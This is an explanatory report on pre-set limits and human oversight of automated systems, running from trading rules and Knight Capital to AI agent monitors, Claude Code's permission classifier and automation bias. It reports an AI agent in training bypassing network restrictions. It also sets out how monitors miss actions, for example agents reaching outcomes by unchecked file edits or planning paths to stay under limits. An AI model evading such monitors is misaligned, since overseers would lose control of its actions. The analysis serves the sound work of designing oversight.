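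The SEC also restricts who may change a limit. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial controls, so only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day, even if the customer belongs to the same corporate group. A broker may hand some regulatory compliance controls to another broker that knows the final customer better, but it must first check that broker thoroughly, put the arrangement in a written contract and remain responsible for the outcome. The SEC was responding to some brokers' practice of lending their market identity to customers, who then sent orders with no filter.

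The US rule requires less human monitoring than the EU's. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but the SEC accepts that they may look for fraud and manipulation somewhat later. Rule 15c3-5 has no equivalent of the EU's five-second alert or its requirement that both a trader and an independent risk function monitor every algorithm. The main human check in the US rule comes after trading. The broker must review how effective its controls are at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

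### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a little over a year after the market access rule took effect, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a faulty program kept sending orders while its staff tried to work out why. Knight was a large American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight agreed to the order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

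The fault was in an order router, a program that took each customer's "parent" order and sent one or more smaller "child" orders to the market until it had filled the parent. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to track when a parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

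In July 2012, Knight installed new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Knight had no procedure for a second technician to check the installation, so nobody noticed.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers processed customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

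Only 212 customer orders reached the faulty code. In about 45 minutes, the router sent millions of child orders for them, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades per customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. Its trades moved prices, so other investors paid more or received less. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

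Knight did have limits. One kept an order's price within 9.5 percent of the best price in the market, but it could not catch a normally priced order that the router sent thousands of times. It also did not apply to orders that Knight had received before the market opened and meant to send to the opening auction, which included these 212. The internal account where the unwanted shares were piling up had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop an order, so it did not work as a pre-set rule.

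On average, Knight's unwanted positions grew by almost $2.5 million a second. An automatic stop linked to the account's limit would have halted the router nearly at once. It might also have halted the router on ordinary busy days, a common drawback of tight limits, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have ended the episode within a couple of minutes. Knight already had similar stops for some of its own trading strategies, which shut down when they passed a limit on profit and loss, but it had none for the router.

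Meanwhile, senior staff saw the large position in the account when the market opened. Their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not generate alerts, and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember each limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. The tool also lagged when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports. Because the account held several kinds of position, staff couldn't quickly tell where each had come from.

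Knight's technology team then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That made things worse, because the old Power Peg code on those servers began to process orders as well.

The Knight case is strong evidence against relying on people alone to stop a fast system, but weaker evidence for relying on automatic limits alone. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and so could a procedure that required someone to read the 97 emails. Both are human controls that would have worked before the market opened, when the staff had an hour and a half to act. The automatic stop that Knight lacked would have given the staff more time, but a person would still have had to find the eighth server before safely restarting the router.

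Knight's staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and the SEC thought they needed it. Such guidance is a limit set in advance that a person carries out. With it, the technology team would not have had to decide during a crisis whether they were allowed to cut off a business that handled a tenth of the market.

Knight had missed these problems in its reviews. When the rule took effect, its compliance department mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm fixed that problem but did not consider whether another system could send wrong orders for another reason. In the annual certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight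 had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that it complied.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. ESMA now expects European firms to apply their limits to both the parent order and the running total of its child orders, a check that would have caught this fault. It prevents a program stuck in a loop from sending an endless series of small orders that each look acceptable.

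### Machinery: the button that may not replace the guard

In factories, the main legal concern is that a manufacturer might rely on a human control instead of an automatic or built-in one. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to apply from January 2027, most machines need an emergency stop that a person can reach quickly. The Regulation's safety requirements treat the stop as a back-up to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The manufacturer of a circular saw can't leave the blade unguarded and count on the worker to press the emergency stop, because her hand may already be in the blade by the time she sees the danger.

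This resembles the SEC's view of brokers, but the concern is physical injury rather than lost money. In both cases, a person with a stop control would often act too late, so her presence doesn't legally excuse a missing safeguard. A manufacturer that has fitted every guard must still provide an emergency stop, unless the stop wouldn't reduce the risk or the machine is held or guided by hand.

The Regulation also controls how a machine restarts. After somebody presses the emergency stop, the machine must stay off until a person releases the device, and releasing it must only make a restart possible, not cause one. If the machine restarted when a worker pulled out the button, it could injure a colleague who was clearing a jam. Traders have a similar rule for throttles, and one would be sensible for the bank's Rule 2. If the agent restarted by itself as soon as the refusal rate fell, nobody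 would need to find out why the rate had risen.

The Regulation requires both a limit and human control for machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. The control system must keep such a machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. An autonomous warehouse vehicle, for example, might have a fixed area that it can't leave. That is a good pre-set rule, but the manufacturer must still make sure that someone can correct the vehicle. Autonomous mobile machines may also need a function that lets a remote supervisor receive information about them and stop them.

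### Weapons: limits as a form of control

Rules on autonomous weapons go furthest towards treating a pre-set limit as human control. The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Commanders and operators therefore have to exercise much of their judgement before they activate the weapon, because the requirement can't mean that a person approves every target.

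The Directive connects this judgement to limits on time and area. A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area that fit the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack (an automatic stop) or get further input from the operator before continuing (a hold). The Directive thus combines the limit with human control, since the limit reflects what the commander intended and brings an operator back in when events go beyond it.

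A group of government experts has been drafting an international text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The draft treats limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration and geographical area as ways for people to exercise control. Of all the texts compared here, it gives the most support for counting limits as human control. The draft fits the theory of meaningful human control, under which the person in control need not be nearby at the moment of action.

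A company should be careful about borrowing this argument. In war, communications often fail and an operator may be unable to reach the weapon, whereas the bank can telephone its loan officer. Military limits can also be far more specific than Rule 1. A commander might limit a weapon to attacking radar stations in one valley for 30 minutes. She is planning a particular attack and can find out beforehand who lives in the valley. Rule 1 has no end date and applies to every applicant, including people in situations the credit manager never considered.

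If a family shelters beside the radar station in the twenty-eighth minute, the attack may still satisfy every limit the commander set, even if those limits are narrow. Limits make such surprises rarer, but they do not help anyone judge one when it happens. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and weapons that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that approach, limits are an acceptable form of control only for weapons whose effects people can foresee well enough to set sensible limits.

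It is still unclear whether any of this will become law. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the CCW's member states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The experts may still recommend a binding protocol, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, stressed. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

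The dispute was partly over wording. Some delegations refused to "negotiate" a text, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss public radio and television. Most states favoured binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier. The experts' list of limits reflects many governments' thinking about control, but no treaty currently obliges states to use those limits.

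### AI agents and public bodies

Singapore was early to publish guidance specifically for AI agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The Framework advises organisations to limit risks before they deploy an agent, by restricting its autonomy and the tools and data it can use. Separately, it advises them to keep people meaningfully accountable, for example by choosing checkpoints at which the agent needs a person's approval.

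The bank's rules would fall into different parts of this scheme. A ban on opening customers' medical records would be a limit on the agent's access to data, while Rule 3, which holds large loans for an officer, would be a checkpoint. The Framework encourages organisations to decide on both in advance, but limiting the agent's tools doesn't by itself make anyone accountable for what the agent does with the tools it still has.

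For US federal agencies, the main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, they must also ensure the AI has an appropriate fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm.

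The wording doesn't favour treating a fail-safe as a kind of human oversight, though an agency might argue for this because both duties appear under the same heading. The duty to ensure oversight is general, while the duty to have a fail-safe applies only where practicable. It would be odd to make the fail-safe more dispensable if it could provide all the oversight an agency needs. Still, the shared heading suggests that the drafters saw the two duties as parts of one task. The EU's AI Act separates them more clearly, with human oversight in Article 14 and fail-safe plans in Article 15.

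M-25-21 is much less specific than the trading rules. It leaves each agency to decide what triggers the fail-safe and who may switch the system back on. An agency could reasonably model those details on the EU's throttle, under which the system stops automatically and stays off until a named person switches it back on.

| Regime | Is a pre-set limit human control or a separate duty? | Who may lift the limit or restart the system? | Must a person watch while it runs? |
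|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading | Separate duty, alongside a kill switch and monitoring | Not the trader alone; a designated person authorises exceptions and restarts | Yes, the trader and an independent risk function, in real time |
| US market access rule | Mandatory automatic control; people choose and review the thresholds | Only the broker, not its customer | No continuous watch; staff receive trade reports immediately |
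| EU machinery | Separate duty; the emergency stop backs up other safeguards | A person has to release the emergency stop before any restart | Not for every machine; some autonomous mobile machines need a remote supervisor |
| US weapons directive | Limits of time and area help to carry out the commander's judgement | The weapon breaks off or asks the operator for input | Not in every case |
| UN experts' draft on weapons | Limits on target, duration and place are means of control | Not settled in any treaty | Not settled in any treaty |
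| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Separate from human accountability | Left to the organisation, which chooses the checkpoints for human approval | Not at every step |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Named separately, under the same heading as human oversight | Left to the agency | Oversight must suit the use; no duty to watch every case |

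## What can a rule set in advance catch, and how does it fail?

A broker's credit limit, a coding agent's permission list and the bank's Rule 1 all work through a monitor, software that sits between a system and the world it acts on. The monitor checks each proposed action against a condition before the action takes effect, then permits, blocks or holds it. An automatic stop relies on the same kind of check. A monitor can catch a harm only if the harm shows up in the information the monitor receives and somebody has written a condition that covers it.

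### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists studied the limits of this mechanism long before anyone built AI agents. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), examined monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. He proved that they can enforce only "safety properties", a technical term for policies under which some specified bad thing never happens. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

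- The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have had.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing the program does later can make up for it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, so there is a moment at which to stop the program.

In Schneider's simplest example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows every step until the program does so, then rejects any attempt to send. Basin (2012) points out that monitors can enforce access rules that depend on a program's history.

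The bank could use this rule to keep payroll records from leaving the building, but it would also stop the agent from writing to the applicant. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces any looser one it implies, though it may forbid harmless runs too. In the extreme case, a monitor that never lets the agent start enforces every safety property.

A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce some sensible policies. Suppose the bank wants every applicant to get an answer eventually. No monitor can find a violation, because an application that has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. A ten-day deadline makes violations detectable, but halting the agent can't prevent them and only makes the applicant wait longer. A monitor that can add its own actions could pass the file to a loan officer on the ninth day. Later research has shown that such monitors can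 enforce some policies that Schneider's cannot.

Discrimination is difficult to detect for another reason. To know whether the agent refused someone because of her ethnic origin, the bank has to know what the agent would have decided about an applicant who differed only in ethnic origin, but the monitor records only what the agent actually did. The bank can enforce a stricter rule that keeps the agent from reading any field that states ethnic origin, but a postcode may reveal nearly as much.

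Even an enforceable policy works only if the monitor can stop the program and the program cannot tamper with the monitor. Somebody also has to identify every way the program could perform the forbidden action. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obvious and others buried deep inside it. If the bank's monitor checks emails but the agent can also write to a folder that a partner company reads, the records can still get out.

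### One refusal, or two hundred

Suppose the agent usually refuses 40 of every 200 applicants. After an update, it starts counting part-time work against applicants, and most part-time workers in the bank's area are women. Each refusal still has an acceptable reason, such as a short employment history or little income left after rent. A rule that checks refusals one at a time would pass them all, just as Knight Capital's price limit passed each of its runaway orders. But if refusals rise to 64 in 200 and the bank has set Rule 2's limit at 60, the rule stops the agent within about an hour.

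Schneider's theorem allows such a rule as long as the monitor treats the agent's whole working day as one run, because the monitor can then count the refusals so far in that run.

Rule 2 reacts only to the total number of refusals, though. Suppose 40 of the 200 applicants work part-time, and the agent used to refuse a fifth of them and a fifth of everyone else. Now it refuses 20 of the 40 part-time workers but only 20 of the other 160. The total is still 40, so Rule 2 does nothing.

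The bank could add an automatic stop that counts refusals of part-time applicants separately. A jump from 8 refusals an hour to 20 would be hard to mistake for chance. A rise from 8 to 12 could be chance, because an agent that treated everyone as before would still refuse 12 or more of 40 such applicants in about one hour out of eleven. Counting over a week would distinguish a real change from chance much better, but the agent would send many more letters in the meantime. The credit manager would also have to think of counting part-time workers, and the bank may hold no data on some groups, such as ethnic minorities.

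### Judging an action by the path before it

Problems can also arise from a sequence of steps on a single application. The agent may be allowed to read payroll records and allowed to email an employer, yet an email to the employer straight after reading the records might leak something. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a monitor should judge each proposed action in the light of the path, meaning the steps the agent has already taken on the task. They define a policy as a function:

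$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0, 1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is its path up to step $i$, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes next. The shared record $\Sigma$ contains relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed action would violate policy $j$.

The bank might write a policy that returns 1 if the agent proposes to approve a loan and its path contains no payroll lookup, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control is a special case of such a policy that typically considers only the agent's identity and the type of action. If each application counts as a separate task, Rule 2 needs the shared record, because the refusal rate can't be calculated from any single path.

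An organisation with many policies has to combine their results. Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that an action violates at least one policy:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Depending on this score, the system allows the action, pauses it (for instance to ask a person), or blocks it and ends the task.

Suppose twenty policies each return 0.05 for the same email. The combined score is about 0.64, so a limit of 0.5 would stop the email even though no single policy scored it above 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues warn of this effect. The formula gives the true probability that the email violates at least one policy only if the violations are independent of each other, and often they won't be. If all twenty policies concern the same attachment, they will tend to be violated together, and the true probability might be close to 0.05.

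The scheme requires each policy to give the same result whenever it gets the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce a decision. A second AI model's judgement doesn't meet that requirement, so the scheme treats its answer as a step in the path, and a fixed policy then determines the response.

The framework shows what information a rule needs, but not how well such rules perform. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments, and two of the three work at Kyvvu, which develops a product of this kind. The framework's scores currently express how serious a concern is and are not measured probabilities, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of such actions are violations.

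They also assume that the agent isn't planning its path to stay under the limits, an assumption they call fragile, and that it stays inside the environment the monitor controls. An agent that can write and run code might leave that environment. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on its network access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

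### How often a second model gets it wrong

When a second model makes the judgement, its error rate matters more than the wording of the rule. The best-documented case is the classifier in Claude Code that replaces permission prompts. By November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in the mode that uses this classifier, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a two-stage classifier. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could persuade it to approve an action it should block.

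Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

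The second stage removes most of the wrong blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent miss rate is the most relevant to ordinary use, because those actions came from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger correctly but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a set of proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

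These percentages have surprising consequences when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and the classifier makes errors at the rates in the first two rows:

| Result for 10,000 actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions blocked, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmful actions let through | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |
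| Share of all blocks that are correct | 1% | 17% |

Even with both stages, about five out of six blocks are mistakes, because there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one. This happens even though the classifier passes 99.6 percent of harmless actions. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about two thirds of the same classifier's blocks would be correct. An organisation therefore can't tell from the error rates alone how likely a block is to be correct.

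Claude Code can tolerate 40 wrong blocks because the agent receives a reason for each refusal and usually finds another way. The loan agent takes 50 hours to process 10,000 applications. If a second model wrongly stopped 40 loans in that time, 40 people would wait for money or go without it, and they couldn't work around the refusal as Claude Code can.

#### Later and harder tests

Anthropic has since reported somewhat better results. In August 2026, it said that the classifier had blocked 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands in a controlled study (937 of 1,053), while human reviewers caught far fewer. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the classifier with artificial examples. The classifier missed 12 percent of these attacks at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret for the second test, which makes it less likely that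 Anthropic had only adapted the classifier to known examples.

The miss rate was much higher in a test with ambiguous requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the goal was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was not, and judged 253 actions that changed something. The system missed 81 percent of the actions that went too far. Ji and colleagues do not claim that this contradicts Anthropic's 17 percent, because they deliberately chose hard cases, while Anthropic measured ordinary use. The difference shows that a miss rate is hard to interpret without a description of the cases tested.

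More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the user's project without a check, and agents often edited a file to do what they might otherwise have done with a command. This is an example of the unidentified routes Schneider warned about. Better coverage alone would not have solved the problem, because among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of those that were not harmful.

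Sometimes a classifier can't tell a harmful action from a harmless one because the two look identical to it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a command that deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. Another file in the project determines what gets deleted, so the same command may remove leftover files in one project and the source code in another. They built 102 tasks with hidden harm like this and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Systems that judged only text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither, and with every one of these systems, most of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

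Wu and colleagues' own system first runs the command in an isolated copy and shows the approving model what changed. With this system, fewer than a tenth of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and only about one in a hundred of the matching harmless tasks were blocked. They did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked. It also depends on being able to undo a trial run, which is possible for deleted files but not for a sent message. The bank can't send a refusal as a trial to see how it affects the applicant, although a monitor could at least read the finished letter before it goes out.

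### Blocks that people cannot easily override

When a rule wrongly blocks an action, it does more damage if the person who notices the mistake can't override it. Hospitals have direct evidence of this from their drug-ordering software, which often warns clinicians about dangerous combinations. Clinicians can click past an ordinary warning, but a "hard stop" either prevents the order or requires someone else's permission.

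Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard-stop alert at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to the alert or a control group, and counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

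Clinicians responded as desired to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the alert group, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the control group. The researchers still ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

The block succeeded by its own measure, but that measure counted a desired response whether a clinician dropped a dangerous order or gave up on a necessary one. The main result also concerned orders rather than bleeding, so we can't tell from it whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused. The bank would make the same mistake if it judged Rule 1 by the number of mismatches the rule rejected.

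A later review suggests that hospitals should be cautious about hard stops after the trial but need not give them up. Powers and colleagues (2018) examined studies of hard stops in health record systems and found that most of those measuring effects on care reported improvements. Some also reported delays to care and clinicians who avoided the blocked procedure. Powers and colleagues concluded that hospitals should use hard stops judiciously and keep revising them in response to user feedback.

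Claude Code also has hard stops. Anthropic says it designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make an exception, but the user can still go ahead. The arrangement suits a coding tool because the user is present and bears much of the risk.

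### The Boeing 737 MAX

An automatic intervention is most dangerous when it acts on a false measurement and keeps overriding people who have better information. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX passenger aircraft, contained no AI but worked much like a pre-set rule. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

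The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare it with the other. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use read far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The pilots could counteract MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it could activate again five seconds later. They could also cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening from its effects. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. An override that works only if the operator already knows the fault and has time to act is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

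The original MCAS had a fatal weakness: it could act repeatedly on unchecked readings from a single sensor. Boeing's redesign compares readings from the plane's two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. It also limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act, so that the pilots can always counteract it. Boeing kept the function, and aviation still relies on many automatic protections.

Rule 1 also relies on one measurement. If the payroll company sent last year's salaries by mistake, Rule 1 would reject everyone who had received a pay rise, and each rejection would follow the rule exactly. Rule 2 might halt the agent after about an hour. The bank could do better by comparing the payroll figure with the salary payments on the applicant's bank statements and holding the case for a loan officer if the two differ. A second source helps only if it can fail separately, so another copy of the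 same payroll file would be useless.

### Limits that no longer fit

A rule can also fail because circumstances change after it is set. When the bank introduced Rule 3, perhaps 5 percent of applicants wanted more than €25,000, which gave the loan officer ten files an hour, as many as she can read. If wages and prices rise and the share reaches 8 percent, she gets 16 an hour. At the end of a seven-hour day, 42 files are left unread, so she has to read faster or let applicants wait.

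Rule 2 can become outdated, so that it halts the agent too often or not often enough. In a recession, more applicants really can't afford a loan, so a limit of 30 percent might halt the agent every day for no good reason. Staff would then be tempted to raise the limit until the halts stop, and might leave it there when the economy recovers. The rule can also miss a slow change in the agent's behaviour. If the refusal rate rises from 20 to 29 percent over a year, the agent never reaches the limit, even though it now refuses 45 percent more people than before.

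Kaptein and colleagues describe this second problem as behavioural drift, in which each step stays within tolerance but the steps add up to a large change. They suggest tracking an agent's scores over many tasks and comparing them with a baseline. Someone still has to choose the baseline and decide how much change is too much, which they consider an unsolved problem. A bank that updated its baseline every month would miss the slow rise, because each month would look much like the last.

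### When the monitor itself fails

Sometimes the monitor can't return a decision because it has crashed or a data source is unavailable. The organisation has to decide beforehand what happens then. A system that lets actions through unchecked fails open, and one that blocks them fails closed. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees, and they recommend also blocking the action when the monitor takes too long to respond.

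This is good advice for an agent that is about to delete files or send data outside, because waiting usually does little harm. It doesn't help where stopping is dangerous, as it may be in an aircraft. At the bank, whether it helps depends on what "closed" means for the applicant. Suppose the payroll service goes down for an hour. If the software treats a missing record as a mismatch, Rule 1 refuses 200 people. If it treats a missing record as a match, the agent may approve loans on false incomes. The bank would do better to hold the applications until the service returns and tell the applicants about the delay.

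A broken monitor that fails closed also looks like a strict one, because both block actions. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AI models that decide whether an agent has permission for an action, such as paying a refund. Each of the fifty scenarios had four versions with the same action but different evidence of permission, so that the action was lawful in two and forbidden in two. A model that blocked everything would be wrong half the time.

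One small model often gave unreadable answers when it had to write its review in a structured format, and the program blocked the action whenever it couldn't read the answer. In one run, the program blocked all 80 forbidden actions, but the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The other 58 were blocked because the answers were unreadable. The program also let through only 10 of 80 lawful actions. When the researchers forced the answers into a valid format, the program still blocked all 80 forbidden actions and let through 71 of the lawful ones.

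Adding another monitor isn't a reliable remedy. On a separate set of 1,215 permission requests, a larger model wrongly approved one and wrongly refused ten. Jing and colleagues then required a second model to approve each action before it could go ahead. The second model blocked the wrongly approved request, but also 171 lawful requests that the first had allowed.

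## How well do people review and stop automated systems?

Rule 1 rejects honest applicants, and the classifier in Claude Code misses some dangerous commands. Whether the bank should use a person instead depends on how many mistakes a person would make in the same job. The bank should compare Rule 1 with its actual loan officers, not with an ideal officer who reads everything closely. Its officers have a queue of files and a recommendation already on the screen. People in that position mostly perform worse than lawmakers have assumed.

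### What 41 policies took for granted

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court cases from around the world. By "human oversight", Green means a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, so a rule written last spring would not count. The documents took three approaches:

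- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stressed that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice. Ten of these concerned controversial American tools that predict crime or child neglect.
- Seven required "meaningful" human involvement, but none of them defined it precisely.

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight of algorithms all assume people can oversee them effectively, and that policymakers rarely cited evidence for this. Most of the research suggested that they cannot. People struggled to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, and when they overrode an algorithm, they usually did so in the wrong cases. Explanations did not help them use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong ones more. Automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the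 system's output.

Green wants a government agency to justify its algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using either. If an algorithm is acceptable only with frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. By the same reasoning, the bank would have to show that Rule 1 produces acceptable decisions, not just that its loan officers are poor reviewers.

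Green also doubts that a right to human intervention after an automated decision helps much. Many people lack the knowledge or means to use it, and the reviewer may not decide any better than the software did. His second concern applies less when the applicant brings a new fact, such as the new employment contract, because the officer then doesn't have to guess whether Rule 1 was wrong.

The survey is now partly out of date because it draws on research from 2021 and earlier, much of it about systems that gave an official one score or one match to consider, rather than agents that take dozens of steps. But the assumption it criticises is still common. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

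Later research qualifies Green's findings but does not overturn them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. People working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses came in tasks that required a decision. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI outperformed people, but the combination brought gains where it did not. An officer is therefore most likely to help with cases she can judge better than the software. These may well include payroll mismatches, because she can telephone the applicant to ask about them.

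### Accepting, missing and wrongly overriding

Psychologists distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. In a commission error, a person follows an automated system's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

Green's examples from policing are commission errors. Officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

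The bank's loan officer would make a commission error if she approved a bad loan because the agent had recommended it. She would make an omission error if she missed something strange in the refusal letters because Rule 2 had not halted the agent. Reading the held files more carefully would prevent some commission errors, but it wouldn't help with small loans, which she never sees under Rule 3. Omission errors are also harder to count, because the officer leaves no record of a file she didn't open.

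People also override correct advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and so detained more people. They were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A bank that treated every override as proof of independent thinking would count such errors as successes.

Some reviewers do well. Green cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm that predicts child neglect. That would fit the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found if the staff had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

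### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, has tested oversight on people who make lending and hiring decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, to simulate work. For the simulated loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, invested it to get 300, and decided how much to send back to the lender.

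The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. In the summer of 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" AI that used both.

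| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| What the AI favoured | No advice | Neither gender, neither nationality | Men strongly, Germans less strongly |
| Choices between men and women | Favoured women | Favoured neither | Favoured men |
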